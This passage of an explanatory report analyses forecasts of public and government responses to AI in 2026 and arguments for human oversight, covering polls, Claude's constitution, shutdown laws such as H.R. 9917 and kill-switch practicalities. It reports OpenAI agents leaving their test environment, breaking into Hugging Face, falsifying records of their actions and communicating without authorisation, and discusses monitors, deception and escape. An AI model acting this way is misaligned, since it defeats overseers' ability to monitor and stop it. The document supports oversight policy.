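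Forecasts of the human response are harder to check. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a track record of predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, because it has not arrived. They also report a survey that asked AI researchers about it in two ways. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap presumably reflects doubts about how fast people would adopt such machines. But rewording a question about the same milestone can move the answers by 10 to 15 years, so some of the gap may come from the wording.

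The best AI forecasting programs now roughly match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals at the forecasting platform Metaculus beat the ten best programs by only 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be chance. A year earlier, the professionals had won by about 20 points. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the programs equal or beat top humans.

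This makes forecasts much cheaper, but policymakers usually need forecasts of what would happen if they took a particular action, such as pausing development. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI programs did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The researchers Alexander interviewed thought the programs had improved since then but were still behind the best human forecasters.

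An accurate conditional forecast can also mislead. Suppose the danger from AI is high in 20% of possible futures and low in the rest, and governments pause development in 80% of the high-danger futures but only 10% of the low-danger ones. A pause halves the chance of catastrophe, from 20% to 10% when the danger is high and from 1% to 0.5% when it is low. Catastrophe then follows 6.8% of pauses but happens in only 2% of the futures without one. These accurate figures would make pauses look dangerous, because governments mostly pause when the danger is already high.

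Forecasters can distinguish what caused an outcome from the surrounding circumstances by adjusting for how much danger there already was, but only if they know how much there was. Researchers at the institute are studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on, which no one can do with a society's response to AI.

### Crisis exercises

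Role-playing exercises offer a rough substitute. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies while AI advances around them. In 2024, its facilitators published lessons from 43 games run over four years. They repeatedly saw races between players destabilise the game, and thought cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

Such exercises are good at revealing gaps. If officials spend the first hour finding out who has the authority to disconnect a data centre, the organisers have learned something important, even if the simulated attack could never happen. Players may also think of responses that the organisers had not considered.

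It is much harder to learn how often people would make a particular choice. RAND ran its exercise on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents only four times. If each group had a 50% chance of making some choice, all four would make it about 6% of the time, so even a unanimous result would be fairly weak evidence. With 43 games, luck matters less, but the games still share a set of rules and a type of player, and players will probably race if the rules reward getting ahead.

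Players in an exercise also know that the wrong choice won't lose them an election or $20 billion, and they usually can't spend weeks avoiding the decision. Most of the people who would matter in a real crisis are absent. The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 began partly with a chance remark on a call about something else. An exercise designer would be unlikely to include that call, and a player who invented it might seem to be cheating.

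Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, much as defence planners work out how to respond to an attack without first agreeing on its probability. This is sensible advice when nobody can estimate the probabilities, but it doesn't help a government with a limited budget decide which scenarios deserve the most money.

### The reaction to the summer of 2026

Many people who worry about AI have hoped for a warning shot, an incident short of catastrophe that reveals a danger in time to act on it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (February 2026) proposed five levels of severity to help policymakers decide when to intervene. The main difference between Levels 3 and 4 is whether people can still reverse the situation. By Level 4, a system may be hiding what it does and working against its safety measures.

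The break-ins of that summer would have been hard to place on this scale. People could still reverse the situation, which suggests Level 3 at most. But METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified records of their own actions, which is closer to Level 4. An official using the scale would still have had to judge how urgently to act.

By September, the American public was worried. A Politico poll found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI someday destroying humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Half of those polled wanted to pause development, as Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, reports. Other polls asked the question differently:

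| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News | Reported 18 September | Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it |
| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans call AI's risks very serious |
| Quinnipiac University | Reported 30 September | 73% are concerned about a possible threat to human survival, and 86% support independent safety standards |
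| AP-NORC | Reported 8 October | 64% think AI is developing too fast, and about 80% want it kept under human control |

The exact percentages matter less than the pattern. Quinnipiac's figure for concern is higher than Politico's for pausing partly because it takes less worry to be "concerned" than to want a pause. The polls also can't show how much of the worry came from the break-ins. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) notes that the Politico poll followed warnings from figures in the AI industry, and people had also been hearing about lost jobs. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is better evidence of a change, but a rise in worry after the incidents doesn't prove that they caused it.

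What people wanted done about AI was less clear. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes both optimism about AI in science and worry that models will harm people on their own. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a computer scientist at the university says Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others. Most people wanted tighter control but had little confidence in either party to manage AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

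Company leaders also called for caution, with some unexpected results. Several publicly supported slowing AI development. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued four companies, claiming that this support amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported. Later that month, Reuters reported that Anthropic had warned of existential risks to humanity in the filing for its share sale. Investors still bought the shares in November, in the largest initial public offering on record. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web.

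President Trump's statements about AI changed from month to month. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press). Three weeks later he announced a task force on superintelligence (Washington Examiner). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg).

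Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had rules in place. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. Bills like this stayed in committee.

The incidents were followed by widespread alarm and much discussion, but no new federal law by early December. This is evidence against the hope that any warning shot will bring prompt legislation. But it is a fairly weak test of whether a more harmful one would, because the break-ins did little lasting damage and Congress had only a few months to act, during an election campaign.

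More surprisingly, the US government took its most forceful action against an AI model that year before companies disclosed the more alarming incidents. Its June order made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order concerned misuse by people and came a month before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the break-in at Hugging Face. The later disclosures led mostly to discussion.

### Did anyone predict it?

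In 2023, Metaculus ran a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from advanced technology. Participants thought meaningful US policy action on AI was unlikely before 2027, but more likely if an incident happened first. Judged by new laws, their forecast looks good.

The workshop participants also wrote a detailed story about how an incident might lead to a pause. In the story, terrorists in 2026 use a model as capable as GPT-5 to hack and blackmail politicians in five countries. The scandal dominates the news, and the United States leads the world towards a treaty that bans the largest training runs. Real incidents occurred in 2026, but no treaty followed. The participants offered the story as one possible future, and only five or six people answered a typical question at the workshop, so it would be unfair to treat it as a prediction. But it shows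 how readily they assumed that public outrage would lead to international action.

From 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2030, which implies a chance well below 1% for any particular week. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the government intervened by issuing its order to Anthropic.

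The order did not count as a correct answer because the question was about restrictions on a release, and Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. Most people would still call it much the same kind of event. The question needed a precise definition of government action, and the government then acted in a way the definition didn't cover. Some forecasters had expected a late date because they thought governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company can publish it. The June order fits that view quite well, except that it came so soon.

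No well-known forecast seems to have described the combination of an early export order, widespread public alarm, companies warning about their own products, a president changing his position and Congress passing nothing. That is a demanding test, because if each development had been 60% likely and independent of the others, the chance of all five would have been only about 8%. Missing the combination is less worrying than missing the parts that would have changed people's plans, such as the date and form of the June order.

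### Where familiar patterns hold

Some researchers, including those who see AI as a "normal technology", think the human response is more predictable than this suggests. They expect adoption to be slow, and Sarma and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether it will be. People took up AI chatbots unusually quickly, but by the time of the review the effects had not appeared in overall economic statistics. Those who expect fast adoption reply that electricity's effects were also slow to appear in such statistics, and that a sufficiently capable AI system could help organisations adopt it.

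Public opinion often moves steadily too. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* used a theory about which moral arguments favour each side to forecast Americans' answers to 60 survey questions in 2021. Its forecasts had about 9% less squared error than a benchmark, but extending past trends did equally well. The theory therefore added little accuracy, though the result shows that opinion on many issues keeps moving in the same direction. This is compatible with the Forecasting Collaborative's results, where experts struggled to beat simple methods partly because such methods are often a decent guide to slow changes.

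Forecasts that combine many people's judgements also have a good record overall. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms, which found that events happened roughly as often as the forecasts implied. But the researchers also found systematic errors in some of the most consequential areas, a serious limitation for anyone interested in AI risk.

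Familiar patterns predicted events quite well in 2026. Only a few per cent of the bills introduced in Congress become law, so someone who knew nothing about AI could have predicted the fate of the Sanders–Casar bill. People who follow American politics would not have been surprised by the gap between Democrats and Republicans in YouGov's poll, or by a company warning about a product while continuing to sell it.

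These successes all concern averages over many people, or cases where the safest prediction is that little will change. A forecaster can use past patterns with some confidence to estimate how many firms will use AI agents next year or whether a new bill will pass. They are much less useful for predicting when an official will suddenly intervene, whether a rival company will join a pause, or how long staff will argue about an alarm. Forecasters have fewer past cases of those decisions, and a single person can change the outcome.

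## How the two concerns are used to justify oversight

The usual argument for oversight starts from the fact that people can't reliably predict how a new AI system will behave or how they will respond to it. It holds that if a mistake could be permanent and there is no track record to judge from, people should keep the ability to correct the system and give it more autonomy only as evidence of its safety builds up.

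A made-up example gives some idea of how much evidence that might take. Suppose a company can let an AI agent work alone or under supervision. A successful job is worth 10 if the agent works alone and 8 under supervision, because checking takes time. A job that goes seriously wrong costs 1,000 if nobody can correct it, but only 20 if a supervisor catches it early. If *q* is the chance that a job goes wrong, letting the agent work alone is better when

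10(1 − *q*) − 1,000*q* > 8(1 − *q*) − 20*q*,

which means that *q* has to be below about 1 in 500. By the rule of three, the company would need about 1,500 independent jobs without a serious failure to be 95% confident of that. If an uncorrected failure cost a million instead of 1,000, *q* would have to be below about 1 in 500,000, and the company would need 1.5 million clean jobs. For a mistake that could end civilisation, no practical number of trials would be enough. People would need some other evidence, such as a good understanding of how the system works inside.

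The example depends on an agent behaving the same way alone as under supervision, which a deceptive agent would not do. It also leaves out what people lose by waiting. If a system could help cure a deadly disease, more people would die with each extra year of testing, and those losses are permanent too. The argument is therefore most convincing for forms of oversight whose downsides are small compared with the harm they might prevent.

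### Which measures address which concern

Some safeguards help people stop a system, while others make up for the missing track record.

| Measure | Concern it addresses | How it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown capacity | Nobody can stop the system | Halts it quickly once someone decides to | Does nothing until someone notices a problem |
| Limited access | Nobody can stop the system | Keeps it away from the accounts and machines it would need to spread | Makes the system less useful |
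| Staged release | Nobody knows how the system will fail | Reveals failures while few people are exposed | Misses failures that the system hides or that need many users |
| Incident reporting | Nobody knows how the system will fail | Lets companies learn from each other's failures | Companies may stop looking for incidents |
| Emergency planning | Nobody knows how people will respond | Settles in advance who will act and how | The emergency may not fit the plan |

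Staged release can prevent a lot of harm if the failures are ordinary. Suppose a model fails seriously once in 10,000 uses. If its developer allows only 30,000 uses at first, the developer can expect three failures and has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the developer releases the model to everyone and people use it a billion times on the first day, it will fail about 100,000 times before anyone has had a day to investigate.

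Incident reporting by one company can also add to what is known about other companies' models. OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face, for example, prompted Anthropic to look for break-ins by its own models.

### Claude's constitution

Developers can also try to train an AI system to accept oversight. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a document it uses in training to describe how it wants its models to think and behave. Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to being "broadly safe", generally above its other ethical values. This mostly means not undermining the ability of the appropriate people to oversee and correct AI during the current period of AI development.

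Anthropic asks its models to put human oversight above even good values because training is imperfect and could leave a model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values that it does not detect. If a model resisted correction whenever it was sure it was right, it would do so whether its values were good or bad, and people cannot yet check a model's values well enough to tell which.

The costs of each policy can be put in a table. The numbers are only an illustration and do not come from Anthropic.

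| | Model accepts oversight | Model resists when it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Its values are good | People sometimes stop it from doing good (loss of 1) | It does the good thing (no loss) |
| Its values are bad | People can find and fix the fault (no loss) | It may do lasting harm (loss of 1,000) |

If *v* is the probability that the model's values are good, accepting oversight has an expected loss of *v*, and resisting has an expected loss of 1,000(1 − *v*). Resisting is better only if *v* is above 99.9%. Some model may already meet that threshold, but nobody has a test that could establish it.

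Anthropic accepts that, under this policy, Claude will not resist oversight even when resisting would be right. The company hopes such cases are rare and says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases, which applies the general argument for oversight to a single model.

Claude may accept oversight in this sense and still refuse to help with something it thinks is wrong or argue against a decision, but it should not lie, sabotage the work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down. If someone steals the model or Anthropic engages in extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping, but even then it should not deceive people or resist shutdown.

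In the Off-Switch Game, a robot that is certain its action is good has a reason to bypass a fallible human. Anthropic tries to avoid this by asking Claude to value safety for its own sake, so that it accepts oversight even when it doesn't doubt its own judgement. If this works, a model that is confidently wrong will still let people stop it.

The argument gives a model with good values a reason to accept oversight, but it may have no effect on a model with bad values. Anthropic therefore needs its training to instil acceptance of oversight even where it has failed to instil other values. Since much the same training is meant to instil acceptance of oversight and those other values, both could easily fail together. People also cannot verify a model's acceptance of oversight any better than its other values. The constitution is a sensible extra safeguard, but people would still need ways to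 stop a model that did not follow it.

### Rules for responding to alarms

OpenAI rewrote its response rules after its on-call staff advised against stopping the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. For the most severe alerts, responders no longer need to prove that an activity is dangerous before they pause it, and OpenAI expects them to do so unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false.

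In the earlier example of an imperfect monitor, 100,000 runs produced 90 real alarms and 999 false ones. Suppose staff can clear 90% of the false alarms within half an hour and never dismiss a real one. They would then pause all 90 dangerous runs and about 100 harmless ones. For tests inside a company, where a pause causes some delay and wastes some computing time, this is well worth it. The unnecessary pauses would be harder to accept for a system that runs a hospital.

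The rule helps only if an alarm goes off. OpenAI had not been running its monitors of models' written reasoning on the tests in question. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, leaving plenty of time for a pause. But OpenAI used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitoring, so detecting it again is a fairly easy test. The company now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests models that use tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

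A thirty-minute delay can also be too long. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute while its faulty router ran, so half an hour would have cost it roughly $300 million. OpenAI says it eventually wants shutdown to be fully autonomous for severe problems, somewhat like the automatic five-second pause that helped end the Flash Crash. That would remove human hesitation, but also the half hour in which staff can dismiss a false alarm.

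The new rules also specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Restarting needs as much care as stopping, because OpenAI's agents regained internet access within about a day of the company restarting its tests in July.

OpenAI is also trying to give its models less reason to misbehave. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods. OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising that a task is broken or impossible and either asking for help or stopping.

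A company that writes its own rules also judges whether it has followed them, which is one reason to involve outsiders. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

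Access to unpublished material can change what evaluators conclude, as it did in METR's October review of Anthropic's risk assessment. But developers grant this access voluntarily, and a critical report does not by itself stop them from deploying a model.

### Slowing down development

Companies can also gain time to gather evidence by developing their next systems more slowly. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to check its models' behaviour and its safeguards. OpenAI reported that this work came at "significant cost". A company that slows down alone also risks falling behind its rivals.

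On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

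Such limits need a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 2<sup>−(1/*N*) Σ log₂ *p*<sub>*i*</sub></sup>.

The text is divided into *N* pieces, and *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity usually falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, so companies could agree on a limit well before anyone reached it.

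Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company could comply with a limit on perplexity while its agents became more powerful. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication increased during a reinforcement learning run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A perplexity limit could therefore encourage the kind of training that may have made that model dangerous.

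Perplexity also depends on how a model divides text. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a probability of 1 in 2<sup>500</sup>. If one divides the passage into 250 pieces and the other into 200, their perplexities are 4 and about 5.7. Measuring predictions per character would solve this problem but not the ones Kaplan raised. His criticisms apply more to using perplexity alone than to limits in general. A limit that combined several measures would be harder to game, but it would give companies more to disagree about.

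### Laws in Europe and California

Companies can drop voluntary measures whenever they want. Lawmakers have passed or proposed several binding measures, which differ in whom they cover and whether anyone can order a shutdown.

| Measure | Who it applies to | Stopping a system | Deadline for reporting incidents | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | Overseers must be able to halt the system safely | None in this article | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest |
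| EU Code of Practice | Makers of the most advanced models, if they sign it | Signatories hold back or withdraw models whose risks they find unacceptable | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | In use since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations | No shutdown requirement | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
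| US AI Kill Switch Act | Large companies that sell access to expensive models | Companies must be able to stop a system, and the government may order them to | 15 days | In committee |

Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar means that halts it "in a safe state". Halting a system does not always make it safe. At Fukushima, the reactors shut down correctly but were still not safe. The EU postponed Article 14 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

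The code of practice, which includes the European Commission's chapter on safety and security, is more relevant to frontier models. It suggests safeguards such as releasing a model in stages, starting with vetted users and expanding access as experience accumulates. Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act that underlies it is binding. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict a general-purpose model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market, and to fine developers that refuse.

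SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish their safety plans and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are valuable because OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. On 18 September 2026, however, he issued an executive order to advance the creation of an AI kill switch. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) cites the order as one of several recent proposals.

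### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

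The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after the bill became law to write rules. Under these, companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. The bill lists four types:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down;
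- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

If the department decided that a covered incident had occurred, it could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The department would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to keep the model's weights and records for investigators, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed the order. The department would then check, by inspection if necessary.

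A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. Asking the department to reconsider would not suspend the order, and if officials did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. If shutting down would cost a company $1 billion, it would take 50 days at the higher penalty for defying the order to cost as much. The government could also ask a court to intervene, which might be the more effective threat.

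The definition of loss of control is very broad. It covers cases where people can easily regain control, so a coding agent that pursued an unintended goal for a minute might qualify. The government's action must be proportionate, which makes this less alarming, but officials would have a lot of discretion.

In another respect the emergency power is narrow, because the department could use it only after a covered incident had happened. An official with strong evidence that a disaster was coming could not issue an order before then. This is a serious gap for the greatest dangers, where people may not get a second chance.

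The revenue test may also leave a gap, because a new model has earned nothing in the previous calendar year. If regulators applied the $500 million test to each model separately, the law would miss new models in the months when people know least about them. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, would not have qualified until 2027 at the earliest. Regulators could avoid this by treating a company's successive models as one system, or by using their power to update the definitions every year.

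### Why the bill might miss the incident behind it

An event counts as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began during a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. OpenAI might therefore have had no duty to report the incident that prompted the bill.

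A lawyer could argue the opposite. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs by the time they attacked Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, also took part. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company could claim that everything its agents did during a test was part of the test.

Some exclusion is necessary because researchers often invent situations in which a model might lie or resist shutdown, and companies might do less testing if they had to report every such result as an incident. SB 53 has a narrower exclusion. The law covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, except in a test designed to produce that behaviour. OpenAI designed its tests to measure hacking, not deception, so they would probably not fall under this exception. Congress could also exclude only what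 happens inside a test environment and cover anything that affects the outside world.

Reporting might have made a difference. OpenAI staff first saw the agents' message board around 26 May. If a 15-day deadline had run from then, the government would have heard about it by 10 June, a month before the break-in. But the staff did not recognise the board as a serious incident, so they might not have reported it even under a better-written law.

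In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected on 18 November to lead their caucus, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, but Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, notes that President Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. She describes AI as one of the few areas where the parties might still cooperate.

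Congress also has to decide how a federal law would affect state ones such as SB 53. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a rival bipartisan bill, would have barred states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors published a summary of a version that would let more protective state laws stand, but the text had not appeared a week later. Lieu wants federal standards to be a minimum that states can exceed.

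### Britain's two positions

The campaign group ControlAI wanted a similar power in Britain. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a proposal, developed with the Labour MP Alex Sobel, to let ministers order UK data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, as a last resort. ControlAI's text would also let ministers act when they reasonably believed someone "may be about to" break the emergency rules, so they would not always have to wait for a violation or a disaster.

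The UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch" on 11 September 2026. The Cabinet Office explained that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", as reported in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (Lloyd, 2026). Less than two weeks later, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to a parliamentary committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which left room for a change of mind.

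On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). The day before, the heads of the UK's AI Security Institute had told him in a letter that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026).

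Britain's situation helps explain why someone might reject a kill switch but still insist on human control. Many of the models Britain depends on come from American companies and can run on computers abroad. Shutting down British data centres would not stop such a model elsewhere, but it would cut off British users of the other services hosted there. An international agreement could apply to the companies that control the models, if the United States joined it.

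A US power to shut down AI models already affects Britain. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that Downing Street asked for an exemption when the US government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June, and that a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) treats this as a danger to critical infrastructure, because defenders increasingly need models that another government can withdraw.

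### Who decides, and what they shut off

In September, President Trump said people "always have something to stop them". In *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Scribner (2026) took this as a hint at kill switches. Frazier and co-author Lisa Klaassen object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

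H.R. 9917 specifies who decides, but carrying out the decision may be harder. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley et al., 2026) examines whether the US government could stop an AI system by cutting its electricity, and concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. Officials might not know where the system was running. Even if they did, many data centres have backup power, which kept some running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. If the companies refused to help, the government would probably have to go to court.

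Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. They criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. H.R. 9917 partly addresses this by requiring companies to maintain the means to stop their own systems. Using those means would usually be faster than cutting the power. The requirement would not help if a company ignored an order to stop its system, or if the system had spread to other people's computers.

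Different incidents require shutting off different things. Feldgoise and colleagues explain that the person who can block a network address, disconnect a chip or close a data centre is often not the model's developer. A developer can close the account of a customer who is misusing a model, but stopping an agent that has escaped from the developer's systems may require several organisations to act together, with more disruption to everyone else. Officials would need to know where the incident was coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controlled that measure and how to reach them. A government could prepare much of that information in advance.

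In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen imagine a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers, locking out the people trying to stop it. A legal order would achieve nothing if the company could not carry it out. But this is also a reason to require a shutdown mechanism that the AI cannot reach, such as a physical switch, and to test it regularly.

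A shutdown switch can cause a disaster if an attacker gains control of it or an official uses it carelessly. The danger would be greatest if one switch could turn off every important model at once. H.R. 9917 would leave each switch with the company and require the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and measures short of a shutdown, including moving essential work to a backup or an earlier version of the model. These provisions would reduce the danger, though a backup helps only if someone has tested it.

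### Abuse of shutdown powers

A government could use a shutdown power to punish a company it disliked, as some observers suspected it did when Anthropic had to withdraw its models in June. An official with that power can also threaten a company without using it.

The bill's supporters can reply that officials have already used a shutdown power under a law written for exports. H.R. 9917 would improve on this by requiring a defined incident, a proportionate response, a report to Congress and access to the courts. But it would add to the government's existing powers without removing them, so an official who found the new procedure inconvenient could still use the export law.

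Its safeguards also have a weakness, because the homeland security secretary has to consult two other officials but does not need their agreement, and all three serve the same president. Requiring independent approval would prevent some abuse but would also block some justified shutdowns. Suppose each of two officials would wrongly order a shutdown in 10% of the cases that did not justify one and correctly order one in 90% of real emergencies. If both had to agree and judged independently, wrongful shutdowns would fall to 1%, but missed emergencies would rise from 10% to 19%.

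A possible compromise is to let one official order a pause of a few days and require a judge's approval to extend it. The government could then act quickly, and a company would not have to wait weeks for an independent decision. A pause of a few days could still seriously damage a business, so the law might also have to require compensation for unjustified orders.

Companies can abuse their control of AI too. A model that never resists its developer is safer if the developer is well-meaning, but more dangerous if the developer is not. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic answers that the model can refuse to take part in wrongdoing without taking control. Such refusals would make it harder for a small group to misuse the model, unless the group could train them away. The case for oversight therefore includes using outside evaluators and legal limits to check companies as well as models.

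### Overseers who do not understand

Even an honest overseer may approve actions without understanding them. If an agent asks for approval 1,000 times and only one request is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 99.9% of the time. A careful reviewer who occasionally stops a harmless action may be right less often, take much longer and annoy the people waiting for the work.

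This is why Narayanan and Kapoor oppose having people approve every action. Article 14 also addresses the problem by requiring that overseers be able to stay alert to "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but telling people about the bias is unlikely to eliminate it. As models become more capable, even a reviewer who reads every request carefully may not see what is wrong with it.

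Having an overseer who approves everything does no more direct harm than having no overseer. The harm comes from other people trusting the approval. A company might give an agent access to its customers' data because it believes someone checks the agent's work, when in practice nobody does.

Organisations can test whether reviewers notice harmful requests by planting some among an agent's real ones, much as airports sometimes add images of weapons to the X-rays that security staff examine. If a reviewer misses half of the planted requests, the organisation knows that the reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a request is safe, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

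Oversight can also involve fewer human decisions. If the software can undo most of an agent's actions, reviewers need to examine only the ones it cannot undo. If that leaves ten actions a day to review instead of 1,000, they have time to ask questions and get a second opinion. This works only if someone can identify the irreversible actions beforehand, and an action that looks reversible may not be. For example, deleting a sent message does not make people who have already read it forget it.
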